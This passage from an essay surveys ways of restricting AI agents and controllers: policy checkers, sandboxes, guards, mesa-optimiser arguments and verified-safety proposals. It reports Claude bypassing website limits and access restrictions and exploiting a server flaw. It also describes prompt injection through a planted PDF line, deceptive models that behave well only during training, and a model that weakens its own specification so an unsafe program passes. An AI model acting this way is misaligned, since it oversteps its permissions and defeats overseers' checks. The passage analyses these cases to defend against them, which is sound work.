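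Unrestricted learning avoids the risk of a misleading proof, but its reward and training data may be just as wrong. Its assumptions are also harder to find. An engineer who discovers that the gauge's readings are a minute late can look up the tank's proof, see that it assumes an exact reading, and exclude the one program that is no longer safe. A network trained in a simulator with an exact gauge may depend on the same assumption, but nobody can find it by reading the weights.

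Learning can adapt the controller to a slow gauge that nobody knows about, if training takes place on the actual tank and the reward penalises overflow. This also works inside the restricted language, where the penalty would steer training away from the program with c = 90 and a = 10. However, the tank would have to overflow at least once during training before the penalty could have any effect.

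## Language-model agents confined to fixed actions

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a mail server or a shop's order database. The model only reads and writes text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. The model's weights may encode any behaviour, and no hand-written grammar describes them, but a designer can still restrict what the model can cause by deciding which of its requests the software carries out.

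The tank's proof covers 27 programs, whereas a proof about an agent has to cover every text the model could write. Because the designer assumes that the model may request anything, a successful proof stays valid when the company retrains or replaces the model. However, the proof can only show which requests get through, and whether a request is harmful often depends on its meaning. For example, a braking mask can compare a distance with a speed, but no such formula identifies a misleading email.

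Agents can also be attacked through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Agents are easier to restrict than cars in one respect, because an agent can usually stop and ask a person, so it nearly always has a safe action available.

### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a design in which the model never operates a tool directly. The designer writes a "finite action calculus", which consists of a finite list of action types A, a type system for their parameters, a set of policy rules, and a function σ that applies the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Their example is a research assistant with six action types: retrieve documents, read one, summarise one, write to memory, send an email,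 and declassify information. Each request goes through three steps:

1. **Propose.** The model writes a structured request, such as SendEmail with a recipient, a subject and a body.
2. **Decide.** An ordinary program, with no language model in it, computes σ from the request and its context, including who the user is and how sensitive the information is.
3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter translates the request into a real command to the mail server.

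Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a paper, and an attacker has hidden a line in the PDF telling the agent to email out the user's private login key. The model may follow that instruction and propose the email. But the system labels every piece of information as untrusted, internal or confidential, and the policy forbids emails with confidential content unless a declassify step comes first. The checker denies the request because of the key's label, without having to detect the attack, and logs the denial. Declassifying is also on the list of actions, so the policy has to control when the model may use it, for example by requiring the user's approval.

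Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. Whatever sequence of outputs the model produces, every action a that the system executes satisfies

a ∈ A and σ(a, parameters, context) = allow

The theorem assumes that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and is correctly implemented, and that every route to the tools passes through the checker. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. The theorem is useful mainly for identifying what an engineer should inspect. The trusted base consists of the parser that reads requests, the policy engine, the labelling system, the adapters and the log. All are ordinary software, and none requires knowledge of the model's weights.

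### Why not train the model to refuse?

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that it can't guarantee that they fail. A model normally receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable record of where each part came from. It has to infer the source from the wording, which an attacker can imitate. Databases once had the same weakness because they received commands and users' data in a single string. The lasting fix was to send the two through separate channels.

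They show only that the chance of a successful attack is above zero, not how often a well-trained model would fail. But even if that chance is small, repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, whereas a correct σ denies a forbidden request every time.

Attacks of this kind do the most damage when an agent reads untrusted material, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. A designer who can't build a reliable checker can instead remove one of these abilities. For instance, an agent that reads web pages and sends messages but has no access to private files can't leak those files.

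### Authorisation and overall safety

The theorem guarantees authorisation, meaning that the system carries out nothing the policy forbids. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish this from overall safety, which would also rule out harm done through permitted actions. Their design doesn't prevent someone with permission to send email from sending a harmful one. An agent can also make a permitted purchase that its user will regret, or send a colleague an incorrect summary.

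A stricter policy blocks more harm but also more useful work. For example, once a model has read a confidential file, anything it writes might paraphrase that file, so a cautious system labels all of its later text confidential. The agent then can't email even a harmless remark without a declassify step. As targets for future tests, Bhattarai and Vu propose that a checker should wrongly block fewer than 5% of ordinary requests and reduce the share of completed tasks by less than 10%. They concede that designing the policy is difficult, but argue that training a model to be safe involves the same difficulty and leaves the rules implicit.

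### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A checker evaluates requests after the model has read the untrusted material. Another approach limits how much that material can influence the requests. Bhattarai and Vu divide the agent into a planner, which reads documents and web pages but can't use privileged tools, and a worker, which carries out approved actions but receives only labelled summaries and extracted facts. The planner can still propose a bad action, so the checker must review its proposals before they reach the worker.

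In CaMeL, a 2025 design, the agent writes its plan as a program in a restricted language before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to email meeting minutes to everyone listed in a shared note. The program has three steps: open the note, extract the addresses, and send the minutes to them. Someone who edits the note can change the addresses but can't add a step that deletes files, because the steps are already fixed. The system still has to check where each address came from before it sends anything.

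This agent design is the closest to the tank's programs, because a program in a small language determines what will happen. However, the plan can't depend freely on what the agent reads. For example, the agent can't plan for a request such as "do whatever the latest email from my manager asks" until it has opened the email.

### Two purchases that are each within the budget

Checking each action separately can miss a harmful combination. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a $100,000 budget and each sees only its own activity. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but if both agents buy at the same time, they spend $105,000.

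In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes to a "meta-agent", an ordinary program that reads the whole system state and checks each proposal against a list of invariants, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". If the $45,000 purchase arrives first, the program approves it and updates the total. It then rejects the $60,000 purchase because only $55,000 remains, and records which invariant it would have broken. A checker that compared each proposal with the original balance would have approved both.

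The invariants come from an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in a field such as medical billing or the disclosure of security flaws. A human expert writes the ontology, and a language model then works out the agents' roles and turns the description into code. The model lists the information each process needs to read or change, groups processes with similar needs, and creates one role for each group. Each agent sees only the part of the system's state that its role covers.

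Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them. As with any specification, this guarantee applies even to a badly written invariant. A person with authority over the system can approve a change that breaks an invariant, although the log will record it. Because a language model writes part of the code, the translation errors found in other specifications can also occur here.

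The design also needs someone to write down every invariant that matters, which is easier for a billing department than for a general-purpose assistant. Dantas and colleagues found that run-time checks were the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, with one study of household agents reporting 65% fewer unsafe actions. But they found that the guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. For a shared budget, the checker can extend its guarantee beyond short sequences by storing a single number.

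### A small language for the rules

The policy is itself a program, and a long one can contain gaps and contradictions. In *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) restrict the policy's language but not the agent's. Their Semantic Router language deliberately omits loops, recursion and variables that change, so it is not Turing complete. Companies already use it to decide which model should answer each request. The paper extends it to agents, where the compiled rules can inspect a tool call before it runs.

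These limits let the compiler check the rules before anyone uses them. If a policy allows requests with a risk score below 0.3 and blocks those with a score above 0.5, the compiler would report that no rule covers the scores in between. It can also find references to tools that don't exist. It gives every part of the system the same thresholds, so a change in one place can't leave an old limit in force elsewhere.

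However, the scores often come from machine-learning classifiers, and the compiler can't prove how those will behave. It can determine whether two rules with simple conditions conflict, but finding conflicts between rules that rely on classifiers takes testing. A correct policy can also act on a wrong score. Chen and colleagues give the example of a detector for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) that gives a real jailbreak a risk score of only 0.05. The policy then lets the request through and accurately records the bad decision. The detector is part of the trusted base, like the tank's gauge.

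### Menus, and rules that the model fills in

The simplest restricted agent picks each action from a menu, and a mask can remove forbidden options before the model sees them. If the model writes its requests freely, the software can reject a forbidden request only after it is made, and then has to ask for another.

Someone still has to write the rules that decide which actions to remove. In *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes them, but only by filling in a form. It chooses from six types of rule, such as "do A before B", "don't repeat an action that changed nothing" and "don't return to a place already visited", and fills in the details. A fixed compiler then turns the completed form into a guard that blocks actions. The model never writes the guard's code, so it can only make mistakes in how it fills in the form.

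One rule came from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. An agent measuring a temperature has to select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure, and doing this in the wrong order can end the experiment at once. Zhao and colleagues compared agents that had no added rules, agents that had the rules in their written instructions, and agents with guards. They also ran the test in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A violation rate here is the share of episodes with at least one broken rule:

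| Measure | No rule | Written instruction | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, violations | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| ScienceWorld, average score | 44.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 |
| WebShop, violations | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The near-zero rates are to be expected, because the same guards both blocked and counted violations. The middle column is more informative, because it shows that agents given the correct rule broke it about as often as agents without it. Blocking the action also improved task performance, by 8 points in WebShop and 10 in ScienceWorld.

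Before a guard is used, the software replays it on recordings of earlier attempts. The guard must block something in at least 30% of the failed attempts, while blocking no more than 10% of the actions in successful ones. It may also block at most 15% of the useful actions in a wider set that includes some partly successful attempts. An early WebShop guard, designed by the model from failures alone, interfered with 61% of successful attempts. On fresh recordings, guards that passed the replay test blocked harmfully in 6.5% of cases, compared with 23.1% for those that failed it, so the test is useful but doesn't guarantee that a guard is harmless.

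A guard covers only mistakes that the six rule types can express. In a separate ScienceWorld comparison, averaged over three runs, 17% of episodes still had violations under the full method. Guards can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Zhao and colleagues tested two existing guard systems on household tasks. Agents using them completed 34% and 30% of the tasks, compared with 80% for an agent that chose its own actions. Those figures come from the developers of a rival method, but they fit the experience with overly strict masks.

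### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines how much useful work an agent still gets done when a checker blocks its forbidden actions. The researchers used τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop. The agent must change a booking or an order correctly while following the company's rules, such as confirming the customer's identity first. The researchers ran 2,970 conversations with two small open models. In one version, the agent acted freely. In another, a checker with the company's rules examined each action and sent forbidden ones back to the agent with an explanation.

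The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. Checking also meant the models had to process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, an increase the researchers call the verifier tax.

It would be easy to conclude that blocking ruined the agents' work, but the comparison with unchecked agents doesn't support that:

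| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed within the rules, no checker | Completed, checker | Completed within the rules, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Agents almost never completed a task within the rules, with or without a checker. The checker left the number of completed tasks about the same and made a few more of them compliant.

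The 94% is also easy to overinterpret. It comes from one model on the shop tasks, where 97% of the tasks this model completed under the checker still involved a violation. Most of the model's violations on these tasks were customer or order numbers that it invented instead of finding out the real ones. The checker was another copy of the same language model, judging each action from the conversation text. Sah and colleagues say such checkers struggle to tell whether a number really came from the customer or the database, which probably explains how so many violations got past a checker with a high interception rate. The checker also didn't always block the actions it rejected, because after three rejections in a row the software carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations, so it had little effect on the results.

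Sah and colleagues propose replacing this part of the checker with ordinary code that rejects any identifier not already in the session's records. This is the kind of rule σ can enforce, because it only requires comparing a value with a list, without any judgement about meaning.

Even with a perfect barrier, a blocked agent still needs another way to finish the task. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. In a separate set of runs, raising the conversation limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success on the shop tasks only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and further increases up to 80 turns added nothing. MetaAct's agents had an easier time, partly because many of their tasks listed other actions they could choose. A good explanation of why an action is forbidden also helps. In a ScienceWorld test with another model, the explanation alone raised the score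 by 5.7 points, while explaining and blocking together raised it by 8.6.

The evidence for the verifier tax is thin. Dantas and colleagues point out that it rests on this single study and needs independent replication. For one of the two models, the finding that agents never recover from a safety rejection on the shop tasks comes from three cases. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones, at 9 and 20 billion parameters, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better.

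### When one action can do almost anything

Restricting an agent to a fixed list of actions helps only if each action is also limited. If an agent can send only five standard emails to 20 approved colleagues, there are 100 possible combinations, and a person could read them all before the agent goes into service. If the agent can write the body itself, a message of 1,000 ordinary keyboard characters has about 10^1,978 possible versions. Nobody could inspect them all, even though SendEmail is still a single action on the list.

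An action that runs code widens the vocabulary even more. "Run this Python program" is a single entry on the list, but it lets the agent perform any computation Python can express, and by Rice's theorem no checker can give the right answer about every program. Bhattarai and Vu's design therefore lets a company add any specific action it needs, but never free-form execution.

Browsers cause a different problem, because the people who build each website decide what the actions do there. An agent may need only "click" and "type" to use a website, but a click can open a menu on one page and submit a legal form on another. The designer of the action list can't know every page in advance.

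Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such problems with the company's model, Claude. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In others it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a payment or an access token, or bypassed the limits of its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

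The journalist Matt Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. People removed a whole group of actions from the list by hand after seeing what the model did with them. This restriction doesn't depend on anyone predicting which form Claude might submit next, or on Claude choosing to respect a limit. But it removes the harmless uses of the web too, and evaluations without live access can't show directly how a model behaves on real websites. The suspension applies to evaluations, whereas some of the reported cases came from the company's ordinary use of Claude.

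A designer who wants to keep some of the usefulness can replace a general tool with specific ones. For example, an agent that needs to know when a parcel will arrive can have an action that looks up one order number instead of a browser. Each action takes work to build, and the agent can't handle requests that nobody foresaw. A programming agent often has no specific substitute for a general tool, because its whole purpose is to write new code.

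In that case the designer can run the code in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the rest of the computer. If the sandbox has no network connection and contains only copies of the files the agent needs, the program can't send those files to anyone or damage the originals, whatever it computes. The code may still be wrong, and it can cause harm later if someone copies it into a working system without checking it. The guarantee also fails if the sandbox, which is itself software, has a flaw like the one Claude used to run commands on a server.

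## Restriction as an argument in AI alignment

A sandbox limits what a program can do, whatever goal it pursues. A more ambitious argument for restriction, from AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), is that if training can return only programs of a simple enough kind, perhaps none of them will pursue a goal of its own.

### Programs that search for themselves

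Evan Hubinger and four co-authors set out this argument in 2019. Training is a search through possible controllers for one that earns high reward. The controller it returns may also search, by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that scores best on some objective. They call such a controller a mesa-optimiser. The designer writes the reward but not the mesa-optimiser's objective. Training selects the controller for its behaviour, so an objective that produces good behaviour during training can survive even if it leads to bad behaviour later.

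None of the tank programs is a mesa-optimiser, because each only compares the water level with a fixed number. The breadth-first search that solved the sparse maze fits the description better, because it explores possible routes until one reaches the goal. An engineer can check the search's objective by reading the code, but might not be able to find the objective in a large neural network.

Hubinger and colleagues use "algorithmic range" to mean the variety of algorithms that a learning process can reach. A lookup table, which stores a separate action for each observation, can never be a mesa-optimiser. They expect a network with memory to become a mesa-optimiser more easily because it can carry out longer computations. Narrowing the range might therefore prevent mesa-optimisers from arising.

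They use a simple model to explain why training might favour them. Suppose training has P units of effort, where each unit rules out half of the remaining controllers. The surroundings present N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can tune the controller's responses directly, but it has to divide that effort among all N kinds. It can also spend f(x) units on building a controller that does x units of searching whenever it meets a situation. The effort that goes into each situation is then

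(P − f(x)) / N + x

The controller can direct its whole search at the current situation, so x is not divided by N. As an illustration, the table shows the result for P = 100 and f(x) = x². In the last column, a restricted language limits search to two units.

| Kinds of situation | No search by the controller | Best amount of search | At most two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.25 | 100.25 |
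| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 6.8 |

When a system faces only one kind of situation, search adds almost nothing, so a restriction gives up almost nothing. With 20 kinds, search doubles the effort per situation, and the restriction gives up most of that gain. This is one reason Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many narrow systems instead of a single general one. The model assumes that building a searcher takes the same effort in every environment. One critic called this assumption plainly false, because many hard problems become easy if a program can exploit their special structure.

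Some restrictions may even encourage search. A program that searches for a route through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A limit on program length can therefore favour mesa-optimisers, although a limit on running time works against them because searching takes time. Another critic argued that a larger network might hold enough rules of thumb that it would not need to search. If so, making the network smaller could make search more likely.

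### Range and inductive bias

Critics also asked whether algorithmic range was a new idea. Machine-learning researchers already use the terms capacity, for how many different functions a model can represent, and inductive bias, for a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. One critic said that adding memory to a network simply changed its inductive bias. Hubinger's team replied that range was very similar to capacity, with more attention to the kinds of procedure a model can learn, and changed their paper's wording to "model capacity".

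A lookup table with a row for every observation has enormous capacity and can copy every move of a program that plans, but it never plans. The new term was meant to capture this difference.

For safety, it matters whether a designer excludes mesa-optimisers or only makes them less likely. An inductive bias makes them less likely but still possible, like Wilson's preference for simple solutions, which leaves every solution available. A hard limit on the language could exclude them by construction, but the designer would first have to define an optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition exists. The designer can ban loops, recursion and memory, and a parser can enforce the ban, but whether the remaining programs can still search in some sense is a matter of judgement.

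### When a narrow range makes the goal worse

Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a wide range may be "both a blessing and a curse". If a mesa-optimiser arises in a narrow space, it may be unable to represent the designer's real goal and may pursue a simpler proxy. Their example is a cleaning robot whose learned objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. In training, sweeping makes the floor clean, but later the robot can raise its count by scattering the dust and sweeping it up again. A limit on running time has the same drawback, because a proxy is often quicker to compute than the real goal.

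The total risk is the probability that a mesa-optimiser arises multiplied by the probability that it pursues a harmful proxy. Suppose a narrower language lowers the first probability from 20% to 10% but raises the second from 30% to 50%. The total risk falls only from 6% to 5%. If the second probability rises to 70% instead, the total risk increases to 7%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the argument can't be used to decide how narrow a language should be.

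One way round the problem is for the designer to write the search. Under a proposal to "whitelist" safe optimisers, every candidate model would contain an explicit optimiser, and training would adjust only a few parameters of its objective. There must be few enough parameters for people to see what the model is optimising, but enough for the model to be useful. The designer could then add precautions to the objective, such as a penalty for large effects on the surroundings.

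For the tank, a hand-written planner could simulate the next hour under different pump settings and choose the plan with the highest value of

w₁ · (minutes above 50 litres) − w₂ · (litres pumped)

Training would choose only w₁ and w₂, the two gaps in this sketch, and an engineer could read both. The sketch becomes much harder to use when nobody can write the objective as a short formula. If a large neural network fills the gap, the network may contain a search of its own. The proposal's author admitted that it was hard to imagine exactly how to carry it out.

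### Whether the fastest program can be deceptive

Hubinger later examined another way of restricting the outcome, by accepting only the fastest program that does the task. A deceptive program behaves well during training and differently afterwards, so it has to spend time checking whether it is still in training. An honest program doesn't need this check, and a search for the fastest program might therefore exclude deceptive ones.

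Hubinger's argument against this hope concerns minimal circuits, the smallest arrangements of logic gates that reach a required average score. It has four steps:

1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". Assume that the smallest circuit for the whole set has to learn, by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
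3. Combine the set into a single task that begins by picking one of the original tasks at random.
4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the set. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore the same in both cases, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. One critic doubted the first assumption, because people use machine learning when they don't know how to write the direct solution, which would normally run faster. Hubinger replied that storing direct answers to a large enough set of problems would take too many gates. For example, a general method that moves downhill is hard to beat for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function.

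Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it applies to any unwanted property. A restriction on the program that training returns may not apply to programs that program later finds. A limit on actions still applies to them, because an action mask works the same way whichever program chose the action.

### Plainly coded AI

Gédéon and Segerie (2024), in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, propose replacing neural networks with ordinary code. A language model would write an AI system as a program and improve it through pull requests, which are proposed changes that reviewers can accept or reject. The system could still contain small neural networks for tasks such as recognising shapes. They expect the system to be easier to understand because its parts would be separate and readable. If a program for screening job applications discriminated against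 women, an engineer could find the responsible part, check the version history to see who added it and why, and delete it without retraining.

Their main precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that was superhuman before it used any deep learning. Over the period they describe, it gained more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. A 700-point lead means an expected score of about 98% against the older version.

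Gédéon and Segerie tested their method by building a recogniser for one kind of flower out of small networks, including one for petals and one for the central disk. It classified 76% of a balanced set of images correctly, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of similar size and 50% for guessing. They call their reasoning "armchair" and leave open whether the method could match deep learning on harder tasks.

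They also estimate that such a program might take 100 million lines of code, since a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million, and they allow ten lines for each. They take this as a sign that the project is feasible. But at 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 250 working years to read it all, so readability might help little. They therefore expect language models to do much of the reviewing, together with automatic tests and simulations.

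A reader raised the problem of authors who want to hide something in their code. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that look innocent but do harm. The harmful part often looks like an ordinary mistake, so a reviewer who wants to exclude sabotage has to exclude all bugs. The reader suggested rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require a checkable limit on almost every loop and ban recursion. Plainly coded AI would then be written in a restricted language. Without such rules, writing AI in plain code makes it easier to inspect but guarantees nothing about it.

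### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, place no restriction on how the AI works. Their "guaranteed safe AI" requires a world model (their term for the environment model), a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification according to the model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its outputs pass the check. In this respect the design resembles a shield, but it relies on a much more ambitious model.

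They rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the tank's limit of 100 litres, are at level 3. A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets is only at level 2. They also require that a specification can be completely satisfied. The tank's limit is satisfied as long as the tank stays below 100 litres, whereas a reward for moving more water always gives the controller a reason to pump more.

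Critics attack the world model most. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They suggest specifying a set of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. The tank's proof already does this, because it holds for every pattern of withdrawals and so doesn't require anyone to predict them. The method works when some useful controller is safe against the whole set. It may fail in rush-hour traffic, where the only controller that is safe whatever people do may be one that keeps the car parked.

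To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they have three replies. The first is that the proof can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a tank whose controller runs once a minute, a one-in-a-million chance of error per step (ε) guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without an error. Raising that to 99% would require an ε of about one in 52 million. The formula shows how good the model has to be, but someone still has to justify the value of ε.

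Their second reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. Their third reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that using a model at least makes them explicit. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, as they were with the tank.

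### What critics say the proofs leave out

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check that the rover's onboard software would not fail because of internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

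Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was near the limit of what anyone had done. Dickson points out that a human body has 36 trillion cells, and that a simulation might have to follow them for years to show that a new virus was harmless.

One reader objected that this criticism addresses a claim nobody needs to make. The proposals include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower property. A machine can check each order against a list, much as an action mask checks each action, without simulating a body. But the list can't include dangerous sequences that nobody has discovered, which are among the threats that worry people most.

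Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is the usual argument for a restricted language, and it is convincing for verifying the system itself but less so for ruling out harm to other systems. Another reader gave the example of a program that triggers an unknown flaw in an online database by sending it ordinary requests. To rule this out, the proof would need to describe every system the program might affect.

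Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of software-testing tools, also argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof from a world model and a specification still leaves someone to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The two activities overlap more than this suggests, since a designer who lists the ways water can enter a tank is both checking the model and asking what could go wrong. For a chatbot that might give harmful advice, however, a list of specific dangers is likely to be more useful than a formal definition of harm.

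### The competitiveness objection

Even a restriction that works may fail to spread if unrestricted systems do better. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into an AI system usually helps at first, but that general methods using more computing power later overtake it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A hand-written language builds in human knowledge, so his argument applies to it directly.

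Gédéon and Segerie answer that Sutton's bitter lesson is to use computing power and search, which can produce programs as well as neural networks. This is a fair reply about search, but a program that people can read also has to use concepts that people understand, and Sutton warned about systems built on such concepts.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the objection to limits on action. A tool AI only gives information, as a map service suggests routes, and people decide what to do with it. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete such tools for two reasons. The first is economic, since if a person's decisions take up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double its speed. The second is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to spend on each problem.

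Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice. The same reasoning applies to any restriction, because the best controller in a large space is at least as good as the best one in a part of it. But learning doesn't always find the best controller, so a restricted one can do better in practice. Stolz and colleagues raised the reward with masks on every task they tested, and Hu and colleagues' small programs beat a neural network in the maze. Restriction also looks worse than it is when the score leaves out the harm, as with the tank programs that pump without stopping.

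The economic pressure to remove restrictions is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can ask a tool which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat this in a loop. The developer's restriction then lasts only until a customer removes it. Restrictions are more likely to survive where a failure costs the system's owner money or a regulator requires them, and where the restricted system works well enough that nobody gains much by replacing it.

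### Proof becomes cheap

For decades, one of the main reasons to keep programs small was the work of proving them correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model can make any number of mistakes in a proof without doing harm. A small program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is wrong, and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same thing.

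A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote them in a project with the verification company Theorem and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library.

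These libraries were not written in a language designed to make proof easy, so the results weaken the argument that designers need a small language to make proof practical. If AI can prove properties of ordinary software with reasonable effort, it also becomes more practical to verify each controller after training instead of proving a property of the whole hypothesis space beforehand.

However, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only particular ways of starting each library's code, with inputs below 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. They show that the program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Almost any program should have these properties, so nobody had to work out a new specification for each library. A steel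 mill or a car needs its own specification and a model of its surroundings, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply either.

The British research agency ARIA has changed its Safeguarded AI programme in response to this progress. The programme, which Dalrymple started, was meant to show that powerful AI could work behind verified "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it stopped funding specialised AI for writing proofs because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

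In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had gone to proof tools instead. Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and turned the programme towards protecting software and infrastructure. This retreat from the original aim of restricting powerful AI itself suggests that the competitiveness objection has some force in practice.

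### When an unrestricted model writes the program

AI systems now write programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need more than a year of full-time work to read 500,000 lines, and the program would probably have changed by then. Clear code doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads it. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. People would still have to read the specification, where Ammann expects trust to become concentrated. The programme is funding better ways for people to write and review specifications.

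A small language still helps in this situation, because a guarantee by construction doesn't depend on who chose the program. If a parser accepts only the 27 tank programs with b = 0, even a powerful model with harmful goals can't write an accepted program that overflows the tank. Good test results would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the model could write a program that behaves well only during tests.

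The model can still choose a program that never pumps, or one that overdraws the well, but there are so few programs that an engineer can find these problems by listing every program. With 500,000 lines of unrestricted code, the engineer can rule out only the kinds of harm that the specification mentions, and the model has far more room to hide other kinds.

The guarantee also depends on the model having no control over the rules. Ammann writes that the programme's approach doesn't require blind trust in AI, but that how much AI can help still depends on how well aligned and reliable it is. Suppose the model also wrote the grammar and the description of the tank's surroundings. It could allow all 81 programs and assume that people draw at least 10 litres every minute. The program that always pumps at full rate would then pass with a valid proof. An engineer could catch this by reading the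 assumption about how much water people draw, without looking at the proof.
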